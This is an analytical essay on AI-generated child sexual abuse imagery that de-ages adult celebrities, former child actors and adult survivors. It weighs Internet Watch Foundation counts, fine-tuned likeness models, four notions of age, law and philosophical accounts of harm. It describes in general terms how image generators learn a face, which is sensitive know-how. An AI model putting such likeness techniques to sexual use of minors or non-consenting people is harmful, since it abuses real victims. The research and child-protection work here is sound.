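# De-aged celebrities in AI-generated child sexual abuse material: real identity, apparent age, harm and law

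## The images in question and the ages involved

In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit that searches the internet for child sexual abuse images and works to remove them, reported that offenders were using artificial intelligence to "de-age" adult celebrities and depict them as children in scenes of sexual abuse. It published the finding in a press release, *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023).

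The Foundation withheld the celebrities' names. According to Metro's *Paedophiles are using AI to ‘de-age’ female film stars into kids* (2023), they were mostly female singers and film stars, and the analysts also found people on one dark web forum altering images of child actors to make them sexual. The longer study behind the press release, the Internet Watch Foundation's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), discusses the de-aged celebrities alongside victims whose abuse is already on record and celebrities who are still children.

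*Generative AI*, a report from a United Nations institute, also counts adults who have been de-aged in images among the victims, in a passage about new ways children can become victims. This placement is odd because a woman of forty is not a child, even if she looks like one in the picture. People who agree that the image is vile may still disagree about whom it wrongs.

### Terms

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video that show the sexual abuse or exploitation of a person under 18. Many statutes and treaties still say "child pornography". The *Terminology Guidelines* (2025) from ECPAT, an international network against the sexual exploitation of children, advise against that phrase, partly because the word "pornographic" can stigmatise the child. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) notes that the word "abuse" also makes it explicit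 that a minor cannot consent. Treaty drafters have begun to avoid the older term, as in the 2024 UN Convention against Cybercrime.

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) defines AI CSAM as any sexually explicit visual depiction of a child that somebody created or edited with AI techniques. The term applies whether or not a real child is recognisable in the image. *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (Internet Watch Foundation, 2026) reports more such images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. The definition is harder to apply when the person depicted is a grown woman whom a computer has made to look nine. Whether the picture is "of a child" then depends on whether the word refers to the woman or to the figure on the screen.

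De-aging is altering or generating a real person's likeness so that they look younger than they are. Film studios de-age actors for flashbacks, with the actor's agreement, and photo apps offer the effect for fun. De-aging is common and lawful in itself, but it becomes a problem when the result is sexual.

### How a generator learns a face

An image generator is a program that produces pictures, usually from a written description. Its developers train it on hundreds of millions or even billions of captioned pictures, most of them from the internet. The leading kind is the diffusion model. In training, software adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to reverse the process step by step. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it a little at a time, guided at each step by the user's description.

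The output is normally a new picture that draws on patterns across all the training images. However, the Internet Watch Foundation cites research in which diffusion models produced near-copies of some of those images.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues distinguish wholly synthetic images from partly synthetic ones, in which AI has altered a real photograph or video. They class "deepfakes" as partly synthetic, including those made by "nudifying", which replaces a person's clothes with an invented naked body. De-aged images can be wholly or partly synthetic.

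A fine-tuned model is a general image generator that someone has trained further on a small set of pictures. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of training a generator further on photographs of cows to get better pictures of farm animals. If the pictures all show one person, the model learns that person's likeness and can place it in settings where the person has never been. An analyst at the Internet Watch Foundation compared such models to 3D models, which keep a likeness constant while the user changes everything around it.

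Famous people are exposed largely because fine-tuning needs pictures, and a film star's career leaves many public ones. The Internet Watch Foundation says that famous children and known victims also appear often in fine-tuned models because enough pictures of them already exist. A known victim is a real person whose childhood abuse was recorded and whose images analysts and police recognise.

Hawkins and colleagues collected the public labels and descriptions of fine-tuned models that anyone could download. They found almost 35,000 that reproduce identifiable people, downloaded nearly 15 million times in total since November 2022. Of about 2,000 they examined more closely, 96% reproduced women. Among the hundred most downloaded models on one platform, 46 were of people from film and television and 25 were of musicians, which fits the Foundation's remark about singers and film stars.

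The fit is only suggestive. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they inferred each model's purpose from its name and labels. They found no models designed to produce photorealistic minors. Their figures show how easily people can obtain a famous woman's likeness, but don't measure how often anyone uses it to depict her as a child.

Some of the models in the study were of people with fewer than 10,000 social media followers, so fame is not a requirement. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, describing developments in 2025, warns that nudifying apps could now make sexual videos, as well as still pictures, of anyone with a publicly available image. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that British authorities advise parents to keep their children's pictures off public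 social media. That is sensible advice for a child, but a working actor can hardly follow it, and a former child actor had no say in whether their childhood images became public.

### Four facts about age

Four separate facts can answer whether a de-aged image "shows a minor", and they can all differ for a single picture.

The first is actual age, which is how old the real person is when someone makes the image. It is a matter of record, and anyone can look up a celebrity's age.

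Apparent age is the age that an ordinary viewer would give the person shown, so an image can have one even if it depicts no real person. It is a judgement with a margin of error. When the Internet Watch Foundation examined a month of AI images from one forum in 2023, its analysts sorted the criminal photorealistic ones into age bands by looking at them. They labelled about 5% of the images they set aside as not criminal "Age in Question", because they could not tell whether the picture showed a child or an adult. The difficulty was typically with figures who looked like older teenagers. Viewers can readily recognise a figure who looks six as a child, but they are less certain around 18, the age at which most laws separate children from adults.

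The next age to consider is that of the real person in the source photographs, from which the maker took the likeness. These photographs may date from adulthood or childhood. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* observes that the existing pictures from which generated images can start may be innocent or abusive. A model that has learned a face from pictures spanning a whole career has no single source age, and someone who later finds only the finished image may be unable to tell what went into it.

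The last age is the stated one, given in a caption or in the request typed into the generator. It may be false, or it may be correct for the real person but have no bearing on how old the figure looks, as when a caption gives a singer's real age of 34. A stated age is still some evidence, since a request for a child of a given age indicates what the maker wanted, whatever the software produced.

Suppose someone uses concert photographs of a 34-year-old singer, taken in her twenties, to make a sexual image in which the figure looks about ten and the caption gives her age as twelve. These four ages are all clear, but they differ. Anyone who says that the image does or does not depict a minor has chosen one of them without saying which.

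The distinction predates image generators. ECPAT notes that the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention separately lists a minor, "a person appearing to be a minor" and realistic images representing a minor.

### Six cases

Six cases cover most of the ways in which these facts combine. In each of them the image is sexual.

| Case | Actual age | Apparent age | Age in source photographs | Stated age, if any |
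|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An adult celebrity shown as a child, made from adult photographs | Adult | Child | Adult | May match the person (adult) or the picture (child) |
| 2. A former child actor, now adult, shown at the age of their old films | Adult | Child | Child, in innocent pictures | May match the person today or the age in the film |
| 3. An adult survivor shown as the child in the abuse images | Adult | Child | Child, in records of a crime | May match the survivor today or the age at the time of the abuse |
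| 4. A celebrity who is still a child | Child | Child | Child | A truthful caption gives an age under 18 |
| 5. A wholly synthetic child | None, as no such person exists | Child | None of the figure; the training data may include real children | Any age given is an invention |
| 6. A real adult who merely looks young, with no de-aging | Adult | Uncertain, perhaps under 18 | Adult | A truthful caption gives an adult age; a false one may not |

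A viewer could not tell cases 1 and 2 apart, because they differ only in the source photographs. Two actresses of the same age might appear in two images as girls of eight. In case 1, software worked backwards from the actress's adult face, so the child shown is a guess and never existed in quite that form. In case 2, it copied the face of a child who did exist, the actress as she appeared on film at eight.

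The row a person belongs in can change as they age. The Express Tribune (2026) reports on an essay by Mara Wilson, the former child star of *Matilda*, now 38, who described the use of her image in child sexual abuse material while she was still a minor as a "living nightmare". Her experience is the older counterpart of case 4 because it involved the misuse of a real child's image, and she warns that generative AI makes such exploitation easier. If someone makes an image from a child actor's films twenty years later, when the actor is an adult, it belongs in case 2. Known victims also move between cases as they age. A victim who is still a child would match the child celebrity in case 4 on all four facts, except that the source photographs record abuse. Once the victim turns 18, images made from the same photographs belong in case 3.

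The wholly synthetic child in case 5 is a generated figure who looks like a child but resembles no identifiable person. The Internet Watch Foundation found people creating such characters and sharing sets of their images, and noted that the models used may still have been trained on images of real children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that one widely used training dataset contained links to actual CSAM. Calling the figure synthetic therefore does not guarantee that no real child's picture was used in making it.

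Case 6, included as a check, involves an adult with a young face, with no de-aging and perhaps no AI. Anyone writing a rule about apparent age has to decide how it applies to that person.

### The candidate answers

Such an image might be harmful or illegal because of the real person's identity, because of the childlike appearance, because of either one alone, or only because of the two together. The reason it is harmful need not be the reason it is illegal.

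If identity is what counts, the wrong lies in using a real, recognisable person. That covers cases 1 to 4, and case 6 if the adult never agreed to the image, but not case 5, where there is nobody to recognise. A narrower version requires the real person to have been a child at the relevant time. US federal law takes this approach in defining an "identifiable minor", a recognisable real person who was a minor when the image was made, or whose image as a minor was used to make it. Under wording like that, cases 1 and 2 can be treated differently even though the two pictures look alike.

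If apparent age is what counts, the wrong lies in sexually depicting someone who looks like a child, regardless of who, if anyone, the image depicts. Cases 1 to 5 then belong in the same category, as does case 6 if ordinary viewers would take the adult for a child. The UK term "pseudo-photograph" also depends on appearance, but that of the image, since it means an image, made by computer or otherwise, that appears to be a photograph. US law has a further category, obscenity, which doesn't require a real person. It covers sexual material outside the protection of free speech, judged by community standards, offensiveness and lack of serious value.

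Someone who thinks either feature is enough will condemn all of the first five cases, though the reasons vary by row. Someone who thinks both are required will not condemn case 5, and will also have to say that an ordinary sexual deepfake of an adult who looks her age is either a different kind of wrong or not wrong at all.

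## What has been found since 2023 and what has been counted

Most of the public evidence on de-aged celebrities comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), whose analysts have seen the images. None of its three main reports on AI imagery, from 2023, 2024 and 2026, gives a number for these images. The way analysts produce the reports' many other figures partly explains why.

### How an analyst judges an image

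Technology companies, government, other funders and the public pay for the IWF's work. Its hotline takes reports from the public and is one of the few in the world with authority to search for abuse images itself. Its analysts cover the ordinary web and the dark web, which search engines do not index and where users can stay anonymous. They leave peer-to-peer networks, encrypted chats and most material behind a paywall to the police.

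For each image, an analyst decides whether it breaks one of two UK laws. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children. Its key test is whether the picture appears to be a photograph, so the analyst does not have to establish whether a camera or a generator produced it. Cartoons, drawings and other pictures that do not look like photographs fall under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which has more criteria and carries a shorter sentence. If the image is criminal, the IWF seeks its removal and converts it into a hash, a code that helps to identify and remove other copies of the picture.

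Analysts then assign each realistic criminal image a severity category, from A (the most severe) to C, and an age band, from 0–2 to 16–17. If an image shows several children, they record the age band of the youngest.

That band gives the figure's apparent age. The published results don't give the actual age of the person whose face it has. In the earlier example, someone made a 34-year-old singer look ten. If an analyst judged that image criminal, it would presumably go into the 7–10 band, along with images of known victims and of children who never existed, and nobody could identify it from the totals.

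### One forum, studied twice

The IWF's best-documented figures come from a single dark web forum devoted to child sexual abuse material. IWF staff identified every AI-generated image that users posted there in September 2023. The IWF's *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024) repeated the exercise on the same forum for 30 days in March and April.

| | September 2023 | March–April 2024 |
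|---|---|---|
| AI images posted | 20,254 | 13,906 |
| Images assessed | 11,108, chosen as the likeliest to be criminal | 12,148, everything left after removing duplicates |
| Criminal pseudo-photographs | 2,562 | 2,985 |
| Criminal non-photographic images | 416 | 527 |
| Share of criminal pseudo-photographs in Category A | 22% | 32% |
| Set aside because the age was unclear | 390 | 248 |
| De-aged adults | No figure | No figure |

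Twelve analysts assessed the images in each study, spending 87.5 hours in 2023 and 130.5 hours in 2024, or roughly half a minute per image. That is enough time to judge whether a figure looks like a child, but it leaves little time to identify whose face the figure has, which the studies did not set out to do.

In the 2023 study, the apparent ages were seldom close to the legal line. Analysts put 2,380 of the 2,562 criminal pseudo-photographs in the bands from 7 to 13, and only 37 showed a child who looked 14 or older. The doubtful cases were among the 8,130 images they set aside, of which they marked 390 "Age in Question". The IWF suggested that this number was low because people who use a forum like this have little reason to want figures who might pass for adults. Young-looking adults make it hard to draft a rule about apparent age, but they rarely came up in this material.

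The reasons for setting an image aside in 2023 also included "Known Adult" and "Suspected Adult", and both have a count of zero. These counts cover only images that analysts had judged not to be criminal, so they do not rule out real adults' likenesses on the forum. Analysts would have classed a sexual image of an actress made to look nine as a criminal image of a child.

The IWF acknowledged the limits of its 2023 study. The study covered one forum, whose users generally preferred milder imagery and imagery of girls, and a few regular posters supplied large batches of the pictures. The finding that 99.6% of the criminal pseudo-photographs showed girls therefore reflects that forum's users and may not hold elsewhere. The same limits applied in 2024.

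The criminal share of all the images users posted rose from about 15% in 2023 to about 25% in 2024. Among the images analysts assessed, the share they judged criminal rose only from 27% to 29%, but in 2023 they had first set aside the 9,146 images least likely to be criminal, which raised that year's figure. The share of assessed images realistic enough to treat as photographs also rose, from 82% in 2023 to 90% six months later.

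Interest in the forum's AI threads may also have grown. Views of new AI threads rose 22% between the two periods, to 319,141, although the IWF had no data on how many different people viewed them.

### The yearly totals

The IWF also publishes annual hotline figures, which exclude the forum studies. According to the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, analysts found criminal AI imagery in 51 reports in 2023 and 245 in 2024. A report is generally a web page, which can hold many images. The 245 reports contained 7,644 images and a small number of videos, and 7,063 of these were realistic.

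The number of realistic items rose to 8,029 in 2025, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). Videos account for all of the growth. Analysts counted 13 AI videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. The IWF reports this as a 26,385% rise, which is so large partly because the 2024 count was tiny, but 3,443 videos is still a lot.

The number of realistic still images, by contrast, fell by about a third, from about 7,050 in 2024 (the total minus the 13 videos) to 4,586 in 2025. The IWF's remark that volumes "continue to rise steadily" is true of images and videos together, but not of images alone. The people making this material may have moved on to video, or analysts may have seen as many AI stills as before but recognised fewer of them as AI-generated.

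These numbers are small compared with the rest of the hotline's work. In 2025 analysts confirmed abuse material in 312,030 reports of all kinds, according to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). AI stills made up 1% of the 449,298 criminal images recorded that year, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. AI videos made up a larger share, about 5% of 63,682 videos, based on the totals in the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*.

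The hotline figures also come from different places than the forum studies. Between April and September 2024, analysts acted on 74 reports of AI imagery, 73 of which concerned the ordinary web. Members of the public sent in 58 of the 74, according to the IWF's *Public exposure to ‘chilling’ AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases*. The ordinary web's share is high partly because most people never visit the dark web. Still, the figures show that the problem is not confined to hidden forums, and the IWF has also reported seeing sets of de-aged celebrity images on the ordinary web.

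### Why the totals may be too low

Analysts label an image as AI-generated only when its source or metadata (information stored in the file, sometimes including how it was made) suggests it. In the 2024 forum study, 86% of the images had no useful metadata. If someone reposted one of these on another site without any context revealing its origin, an analyst could easily record it as an ordinary photograph. The IWF acknowledges that this is increasingly likely and that its analysts may have seen more AI images and videos than they have labelled as such.

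This problem gets worse as generators improve. An overly polished look used to be a common clue that an image was AI-generated, but analysts found in 2025 that it was no longer reliable, because many AI images were as grainy and badly lit as real photographs. Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, writes in the foreword to the 2026 report that her experts can often identify some imagery as synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know the event never happened.

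Recognition of that kind might also work for a film star. An analyst who knows an actress's face and approximate age has good reason to suspect that an image showing her as a child is AI-generated. This method would not work for an adult nobody at the hotline recognises, and some people whose likenesses circulate in fine-tuned models have only small followings.

The IWF also cannot see much of the material, because people can run generators offline and share the results in encrypted networks. The annual totals depend in part on where its analysts search. In 2023 the IWF explained that its limited resources generally went to places known to hold large amounts of photographic abuse imagery, and that moving those resources to AI material would raise the AI figures.

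The totals count files, so the number of people depicted is not necessarily higher than the totals. The IWF warns that the same child may appear repeatedly, since some creators make large sets of images of one child. This seriously limits what the totals can show about whether a real person is depicted and who that person is, and finding more files would not remove the limitation.

### Models of particular people

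Counts of fine-tuned models come closer to identifying people, because each model is usually meant to reproduce one person's likeness. In 2023 the IWF found just over 100 posts on one forum in which users claimed to share models for making abuse imagery, and the most popular threads had tens of thousands of views.

The IWF had no remit to test the models, so it could not confirm that they produced what was claimed. It also thought a definite total was impossible to obtain.

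The 2024 update reports that one user had shared a page of links to models of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. Many of the models came with versions that made the child older or younger. The maker can therefore choose the age of the figure in the picture, even when every source photograph shows the victim at one age.

At least one of those victims, a survivor whom the IWF calls Olivia, is now an adult. The images of her abuse date from when she was between three and eight, and by 2026 she was in her twenties. New images from a model of her are therefore a documented case of an adult survivor shown as the child in the abuse images. Others among the 128 may be in the same position, but the IWF does not give their ages.

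By 2025, people were also selling access to such models. Analysts found subscription sites where customers could choose from several models of children and generate their own images. Some of the models were clearly based on known victims.

In December 2025 the IWF examined a dark web forum where 202 models were available, including likenesses of known victims, child actors, influencers and child sports celebrities. This is the largest count of its kind in the three reports. It can't be compared directly with the 100 or so posts from 2023, because it counts models rather than posts and the IWF does not say whether both figures come from the same forum.

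The number of recognisable individuals reproduced by the 202 models is unknown. Some of the models were for producing particular sexual content and did not reproduce anyone, and the IWF gives no breakdown.

The phrase "child actors" is also ambiguous. It could mean performers who are children today or performers who were children when they made their films and are now thirty or forty. A viewer may be unable to tell which, because a model trained on a child's film performances will produce a child either way. The IWF leaves the ages of the "influencers" open too. Some of the 202 models could well be of people who are now adults, but the report does not establish that any of the actors or influencers were adults.

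Model counts may also become less informative. Analysts have found that some newer generators can produce a convincing likeness of a particular child without fine-tuning, so a future fall in the number of models on a forum might only mean that its users no longer need them.

### Where the de-aged adults appear

De-aged celebrities appear in one sentence of the 2023 report, in the foreword by Susie Hargreaves, then chief executive. She lists them among the things the organisation was seeing, alongside abuse imagery that used the likenesses of celebrity children. The accompanying press release repeats the point. The later chapters, including the one on models, cover known victims and famous children but not adults.

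The report's stated scope may partly explain this. The IWF excluded sexual images of non-consenting adults as a related topic for others to study. A de-aged image falls both inside and outside that scope, because it shows a non-consenting adult as a child. An analyst applying UK law would treat it as an image of a child and would have no particular reason to make a separate note about the adult.

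The 2024 update is the most specific of the three reports about de-aged adults, and it moves them from the foreword into the findings. It says analysts had seen AI abuse imagery of celebrities "multiple times" on ordinary websites that anyone can visit, some of it in sets. Some images showed famous children and others showed de-aged famous adults. The IWF does not say how many images or sites there were, or how many adults it recognised.

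The 2026 report does not mention de-aged adults. It describes Mara Wilson as a victim of AI-generated abuse material, but that seems to be a mistake. The images she wrote about date from her childhood, long before today's generators existed, so hers is not a case of someone using AI to de-age an adult.

The lack of any mention in 2026 is probably not a sign that the practice has faded. The IWF never tracked it as a category, so its absence from a later report is weak evidence. The tools had become easier to use in the meantime, and nothing in the 2026 findings suggests that offenders had lost interest in famous people. The scale is unknown, and the reports firmly support only that analysts saw de-aged adults in 2023 and had seen them more than once on the ordinary web by mid-2024.

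Counting complaints from the people depicted would not fill the gap, because the existing system for reporting is also built around children. The IWF helps to run Report Remove, a confidential service through which people under 18 in the UK can ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. According to the 2026 report, 21% of reports to the service involved digitally altered images, and an IWF notice from August 2026 refers to hundreds of under-18s who say the imagery they reported is fake or manipulated. A 40-year-old actress cannot use the service, even if the picture shows her as a girl of eight, so nothing she does about it will appear in those figures.

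In a peer-reviewed paper for a 2025 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Hawkins and colleagues counted publicly shared models of real people, whatever their purpose. They found almost 35,000, far more than the 202 on the IWF's forum, but the two numbers measure different things. Most of the 35,000 were openly available, and a model of a singer can be used to make a harmless portrait as well as a sexual image. Many of the models did have labels that pointed to sexual uses, and the researchers found that hosting sites' bans on such content had loopholes and were poorly enforced. They thought their results were "likely a fraction of the full story".

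Their count could not have detected de-aging, though, because they would have counted a model of an adult singer as a model of an adult even if someone used it only to depict her as a child.

One set of researchers counted real adults without seeing the images, while the IWF's analysts saw the images and recorded how old the figures looked. Estimating how common de-aged images are would require knowing, for each image, both whether it depicts a real adult and how old the figure looks. The IWF is better placed than most to collect this information because it has legal permission to view and keep the material. Its analysts could note when they recognised an adult's face on a child's body. That count would be a minimum, because it would miss adults they did not recognise.

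## Harm to the real person shown

Even a complete count of de-aged images would not settle whom they wrong. The obvious candidate is the person whose face is in the picture, and the argument for that answer has three premises:

1. A recognisable likeness belongs to somebody.
2. Anyone who uses it sexually without that person's consent wrongs them.
3. This is so even if there was no camera and no sexual act.

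If these premises are true, someone who makes a sexual image of a 34-year-old singer as a ten-year-old girl has wronged the singer, and nobody needs to estimate how old the figure looks to establish this. But it also follows that a sexual deepfake of the singer at 34 wrongs the singer in the same way. Most people would think the image of the ten-year-old is worse, and the argument as it stands can't explain why.

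### Whose face it is

The philosopher de Ruiter (2021) argues that people's image and voice are so closely linked to who they are that protection against realistic manipulation of them should be a fundamental moral right. In this sense, a famous person's image belongs to them even though a photographer or studio usually owns the copyright in pictures of them. A singer who had signed away the rights to every photograph of herself would still have this moral right.

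The word "recognisable" is harder to apply. A former child actor shown at the age she was in her old films is recognisable, because anyone who saw the films knows the face. The singer's childlike face is only a guess at how she looked, and a friend from primary school might not know it. Fans will probably still see the resemblance if the figure looks sixteen, but they may not if it looks three, and then only a caption connects the picture with her. Without the caption, the only connection is that someone used her photographs to make it. So the claim that the image wrongs *her* gets weaker the younger the figure looks, while the image itself seems, if anything, to get worse.

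Very few people could name the survivor whom the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) calls by the pseudonym Olivia, but some people know her face. *The horror and the heartbreak* (IWF, 2024) reports that IWF analysts were seeing her every day in their work by 2018 and that offenders collect images of her. "Recognisable" therefore has to mean recognisable to somebody. If it meant widely recognisable, the argument would cover film stars but not Olivia, who has the most to fear from being recognised.

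Some images also show more than one real person. If someone puts the singer's face on a child in an existing abuse picture, the child whose body is still visible is a victim too, even though no viewer could identify her. Defining the harm by whether viewers recognize the person shown leaves that child out.

### Consent and fame

De Ruiter argues that whether a deepfake is wrong depends on whether the person would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended. She considers the most distinctive wrong to be portraying people in ways they would be unwilling to be portrayed. An actor who agrees to look twenty years younger in a flashback has no such complaint. Because the account depends on what the person *would* say, it also covers a singer who has never heard of the image.

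Unwillingness can't be enough by itself to make an image wrong, though, because politicians have to put up with cartoons they hate. De Ruiter's other two factors, deception and intent, help distinguish the cases. A cartoon deceives nobody, and its maker usually intends to criticise. Neither defence applies to a realistic sexual image of a singer as a child.

Famous people who sell the use of their likeness consent only to particular uses of it. They know that they can't control gossip, satire or unflattering photographs, but accepting these does not mean accepting everything else. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes Laura, a sex worker in the UK who is used to putting lewd photographs of herself online. She felt sick and betrayed when she came across a fake picture of herself kissing somebody famous. If Laura's work does not amount to consent to a fake kiss, an actress's work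 can hardly amount to consent to a fake sexual image of herself at nine.

Politicians, who are highly public figures, do not seem to regard sexual deepfakes as part of the job either. The Prindle Institute's *Deepfake Porn and the Pervert's Dilemma* recounts that the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has spoken of the harm and difficulty of being the subject of one. Her case involved no de-aging.

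The reply is even weaker for the other two groups. A former child actor became famous before she was old enough to consent, and adults signed the contracts. A survivor's images became widely known because someone committed a crime and others shared the record of it. Some survivors later choose to speak in public, but it would be perverse to treat that decision as permission, and it can expose them to more abuse. One survivor, writing for openDemocracy, describes fifteen years of stalkers, death threats and abusive messages since somebody uploaded a recording of a childhood assault. The harassment grew much worse once the writer began to speak publicly about technology and trauma.

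One can also accept that consent matters but question the emphasis on sex. Räsänen (2026) argues in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn* that anyone who accepts online sex work can't consistently judge pornographic deepfakes to be worse than other deepfakes. On this view, if selling sexual pictures of oneself is acceptable work, sexual content isn't special, and a fake sex scene should be judged the same as a fake speech also made without consent. The people in the fake could still object, but the word "sexually" would add nothing to the second premise.

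Even if Räsänen's comparison holds for adults, it does not carry over easily to de-aged images. It depends on an acceptable original, the sexual picture that an adult chooses to publish, and no such picture of a ten-year-old is acceptable. This answers the challenge, but it relies on the figure looking like a child, which the identity argument was supposed to do without.

### The image that nobody else sees

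The philosopher Carl Öhman describes a puzzle about sexual deepfakes that their makers keep private. He calls it the "pervert's dilemma", and John Danaher sets it out on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2020). Most people think an ordinary sexual fantasy about somebody is permissible, but they tend to object to a deepfake with the same content. Öhman doubts that giving the fantasy material form can make a significant moral difference.

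A fair comparison also requires that the woman can never find out and that nobody can ever copy the file. She would then suffer no distress, lose no work and face no gossip, so if she has been wronged at all, it must be for some other reason.

Öhman looks for that reason in the wider practice of consuming deepfakes. He argues that this practice harms women as a group, which no one would notice by examining a single video. He may be right, but the complaint then belongs to women as a group, and the identity argument was meant to show that the singer in particular has one.

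Its defenders can instead argue that people may be wronged without being harmed in any way they would notice. A man who secretly watches his neighbour undress wrongs her even if she never learns of it. The comparison is imperfect, because he sees the neighbour's real body, whereas a deepfake reveals nothing true about the singer's. In both cases, though, someone makes sexual use of a person who would refuse if asked. That will be enough for readers who already accept the premise about consent, but I doubt the analogy alone could persuade others.

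The dilemma applies less to de-aged images than to ordinary deepfakes. Danaher specifies that the fantasies generally thought permissible are generic, or "plain-vanilla", ones. A sexual fantasy about a child is not in that category, so a private image of the singer as a ten-year-old can't be defended by comparing it to a fantasy that people consider innocent. Here too, though, the figure's childlike appearance is enough to establish this, and the singer's identity adds little.

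The conditions of the thought experiment are also hard to meet in practice. Files leak, and the IWF has found sets of de-aged celebrity images on ordinary websites. For a survivor such as Olivia, the conditions are never met, because anyone who makes a new image of her needs either the pictures of her abuse or a model that somebody else trained on them, and other people have already passed that material around.

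An image that nobody else will ever see may harm nobody in a philosopher's example, but a real person depicted in an image can never know that nobody else will see it. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *First of its Kind Data on the Role of the Internet* reports on a survey of 150 adults whose childhood sexual abuse had been recorded. Of these, 61% believed the recordings had gone online and 38% were unsure. One survivor told the Centre that "even just the possibility" of someone watching those moments denied her any kind of closure.

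### What people say about images of themselves

Whether such images can wrong someone when no camera or real act was involved depends partly on what they do to people. A few of the people concerned have spoken about this, though their situations differ.

Wetherill (2026), in PinkNews, reports that Mara Wilson has described the lasting impact of finding fabricated abuse images of herself online as a child. She was still writing about them at 38, in a Guardian essay of January 2026. Her account is good evidence that a fabricated picture can badly hurt the person it shows.

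Wilson's experience is less direct evidence about the former child actor in case 2, who is already an adult when someone depicts her as a child. Wilson was a child both when the pictures were made and when she found them. A 38-year-old woman who discovers such an image today has more power to act and more people to turn to. She may therefore react differently, or she may react in much the same way because she sees her own childhood face.

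"Megan" is the pseudonym of a survivor who spoke to the Guardian in June 2024, more than a decade after her abuse. The IWF reports that she feared manipulated images would make the abuse look harmless, or even make it seem that she had enjoyed it. Over twelve months, she had grown more and more distressed by the thought that somebody could do this to her images, whether or not anyone had. Her fear is specific to fabrication because the original images, terrible as they are, at least show that she was a victim, and altered versions could hide that.

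Police rescued Olivia in 2013, five years after the abuse began, and by 2024 anyone who knew where to look could download an AI model of her for free. She has not described the effect of this herself. The Internet Watch Foundation bases its account of what she may be going through on conversations with other adults whose images continue to circulate, and it calls their experience "mental torture". Its account is a reasonable inference about Olivia and should not be cited as her own testimony.

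The largest body of evidence from survivors is the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Survivors' Survey* (2017). The Centre runs Canada's national tipline for online child sexual exploitation. It invited adults whose childhood abuse had been recorded to answer an online questionnaire, mostly in their own words, and analysed 150 responses. Respondents could skip questions, so the number of answers varies widely between questions.

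| Subject of the question | People who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about recognition by someone who has seen the images | 103 | 69% worry |
| Actual recognition, online or in person | 99 | 30 people reported it |
| Being targeted by someone who had seen the images | 28 | 23 people reported it |
| How the imagery affects them differently from the abuse itself | 78 | 67% mentioned its permanence or endless distribution, 35% powerlessness, 26% shame and humiliation, 22% a feeling of being abused over and over |

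Among 21 people who gave details of being targeted, 71% described further victimisation, such as assault, stalking or sexual propositions, and 43% described blackmail or threats. Of respondents under 40, 80% feared being recognised, compared with half of older respondents. This may be because younger adults still look more like the children in the pictures, although the Centre does not test that explanation.

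The sample was not random, so these figures describe only the people who answered. The Centre and its partners promoted the survey, and the Centre acknowledges that they may have reached mainly people already in touch with victim support. Nearly half of the respondents had lived in the Netherlands when the abuse took place, because a large victim network there could spread word of the survey. About half had suffered organised abuse by several offenders. The Centre could not ask respondents to clarify their answers or rule out that someone had answered twice. A shorter second edition brought the total to 250 survivors, according to End Violence's *Survivor voices come to light in the second International Survivors’ Survey*, but the added responses do not in themselves make the sample representative.

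In its 2026 report, the IWF writes that 87% experienced additional harm, including stalking and blackmail, which seems to cover everyone in the survey. In the survey itself, the 87% refers to "further trauma" among the 15 people who explained how recognition had affected them. Stalking and blackmail come from the separate question about being targeted.

The survey predates AI imagery and concerns recordings of real abuse, so it can't show that a fabricated picture would do the same damage. Ó Ciardha and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether AI images will produce distinct patterns of trauma, but they warn that the images could distort survivors' memories of what happened. Still, much of what respondents found hardest, including permanence, powerlessness and the risk of recognition, also applies to a convincing fake.

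AI might even increase the risk that a survivor is recognised, because some models of known victims can make the child look older. An image of a survivor at sixteen, made from photographs of her at seven, could look more like her adult face. She would then have to fear recognition by strangers who might never have connected her with the original pictures.

This fear has no real counterpart for the singer, because viewers are supposed to know who she is and she has no hidden past for them to discover. The 69% figure is therefore evidence about survivors, not about how a de-aged celebrity feels. None of the celebrities the IWF saw has been identified, and none of Wilson, Megan and Ocasio-Cortez has described being de-aged as an adult. Without such testimony, the claim that these images hurt the singer rests on an analogy with people in similar situations, which I think is a good one.

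### What de-aging adds

A sexual deepfake that shows the singer as an adult already uses her likeness without her consent. If de-aging makes things worse for *her*, it must harm her in some further way.

Kirkpatrick, another philosopher, finds that existing accounts of deepfakes concentrate on psychological and reputational harm to victims, on damage to people's ability to trust images and sounds, and on how deepfakes perpetuate social injustice. Of the harms to the person shown, de-aging probably changes reputational harm the most. An ordinary deepfake may lead people to believe that an actress took part in pornography, while a de-aged one shows her as a child, who can't consent, and so as the victim of a crime. People who think it is real will believe she was abused as a child and may draw conclusions about the adults who were around her.

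How much this matters depends on what viewers already know. A picture of the singer at ten may fool few people if her actual childhood photographs are well known and look different. A picture of the former child actor is more likely to be believed because it shows the face she had at that age, and her parents and the people she worked with may come under suspicion. In the survivor's case, viewers correctly think that somebody abused her but are misled about what happened, which is the kind of falsehood Megan fears.

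Correcting the record also harms the singer, because she has to respond to a question that nobody was entitled to ask her. She can deny an ordinary deepfake by saying that she never made the film. With a de-aged sexual image, she has to either tell the public that nobody sexually abused her as a child or keep quiet and let people wonder. If somebody did abuse her and she has never spoken about it, either choice may be painful.

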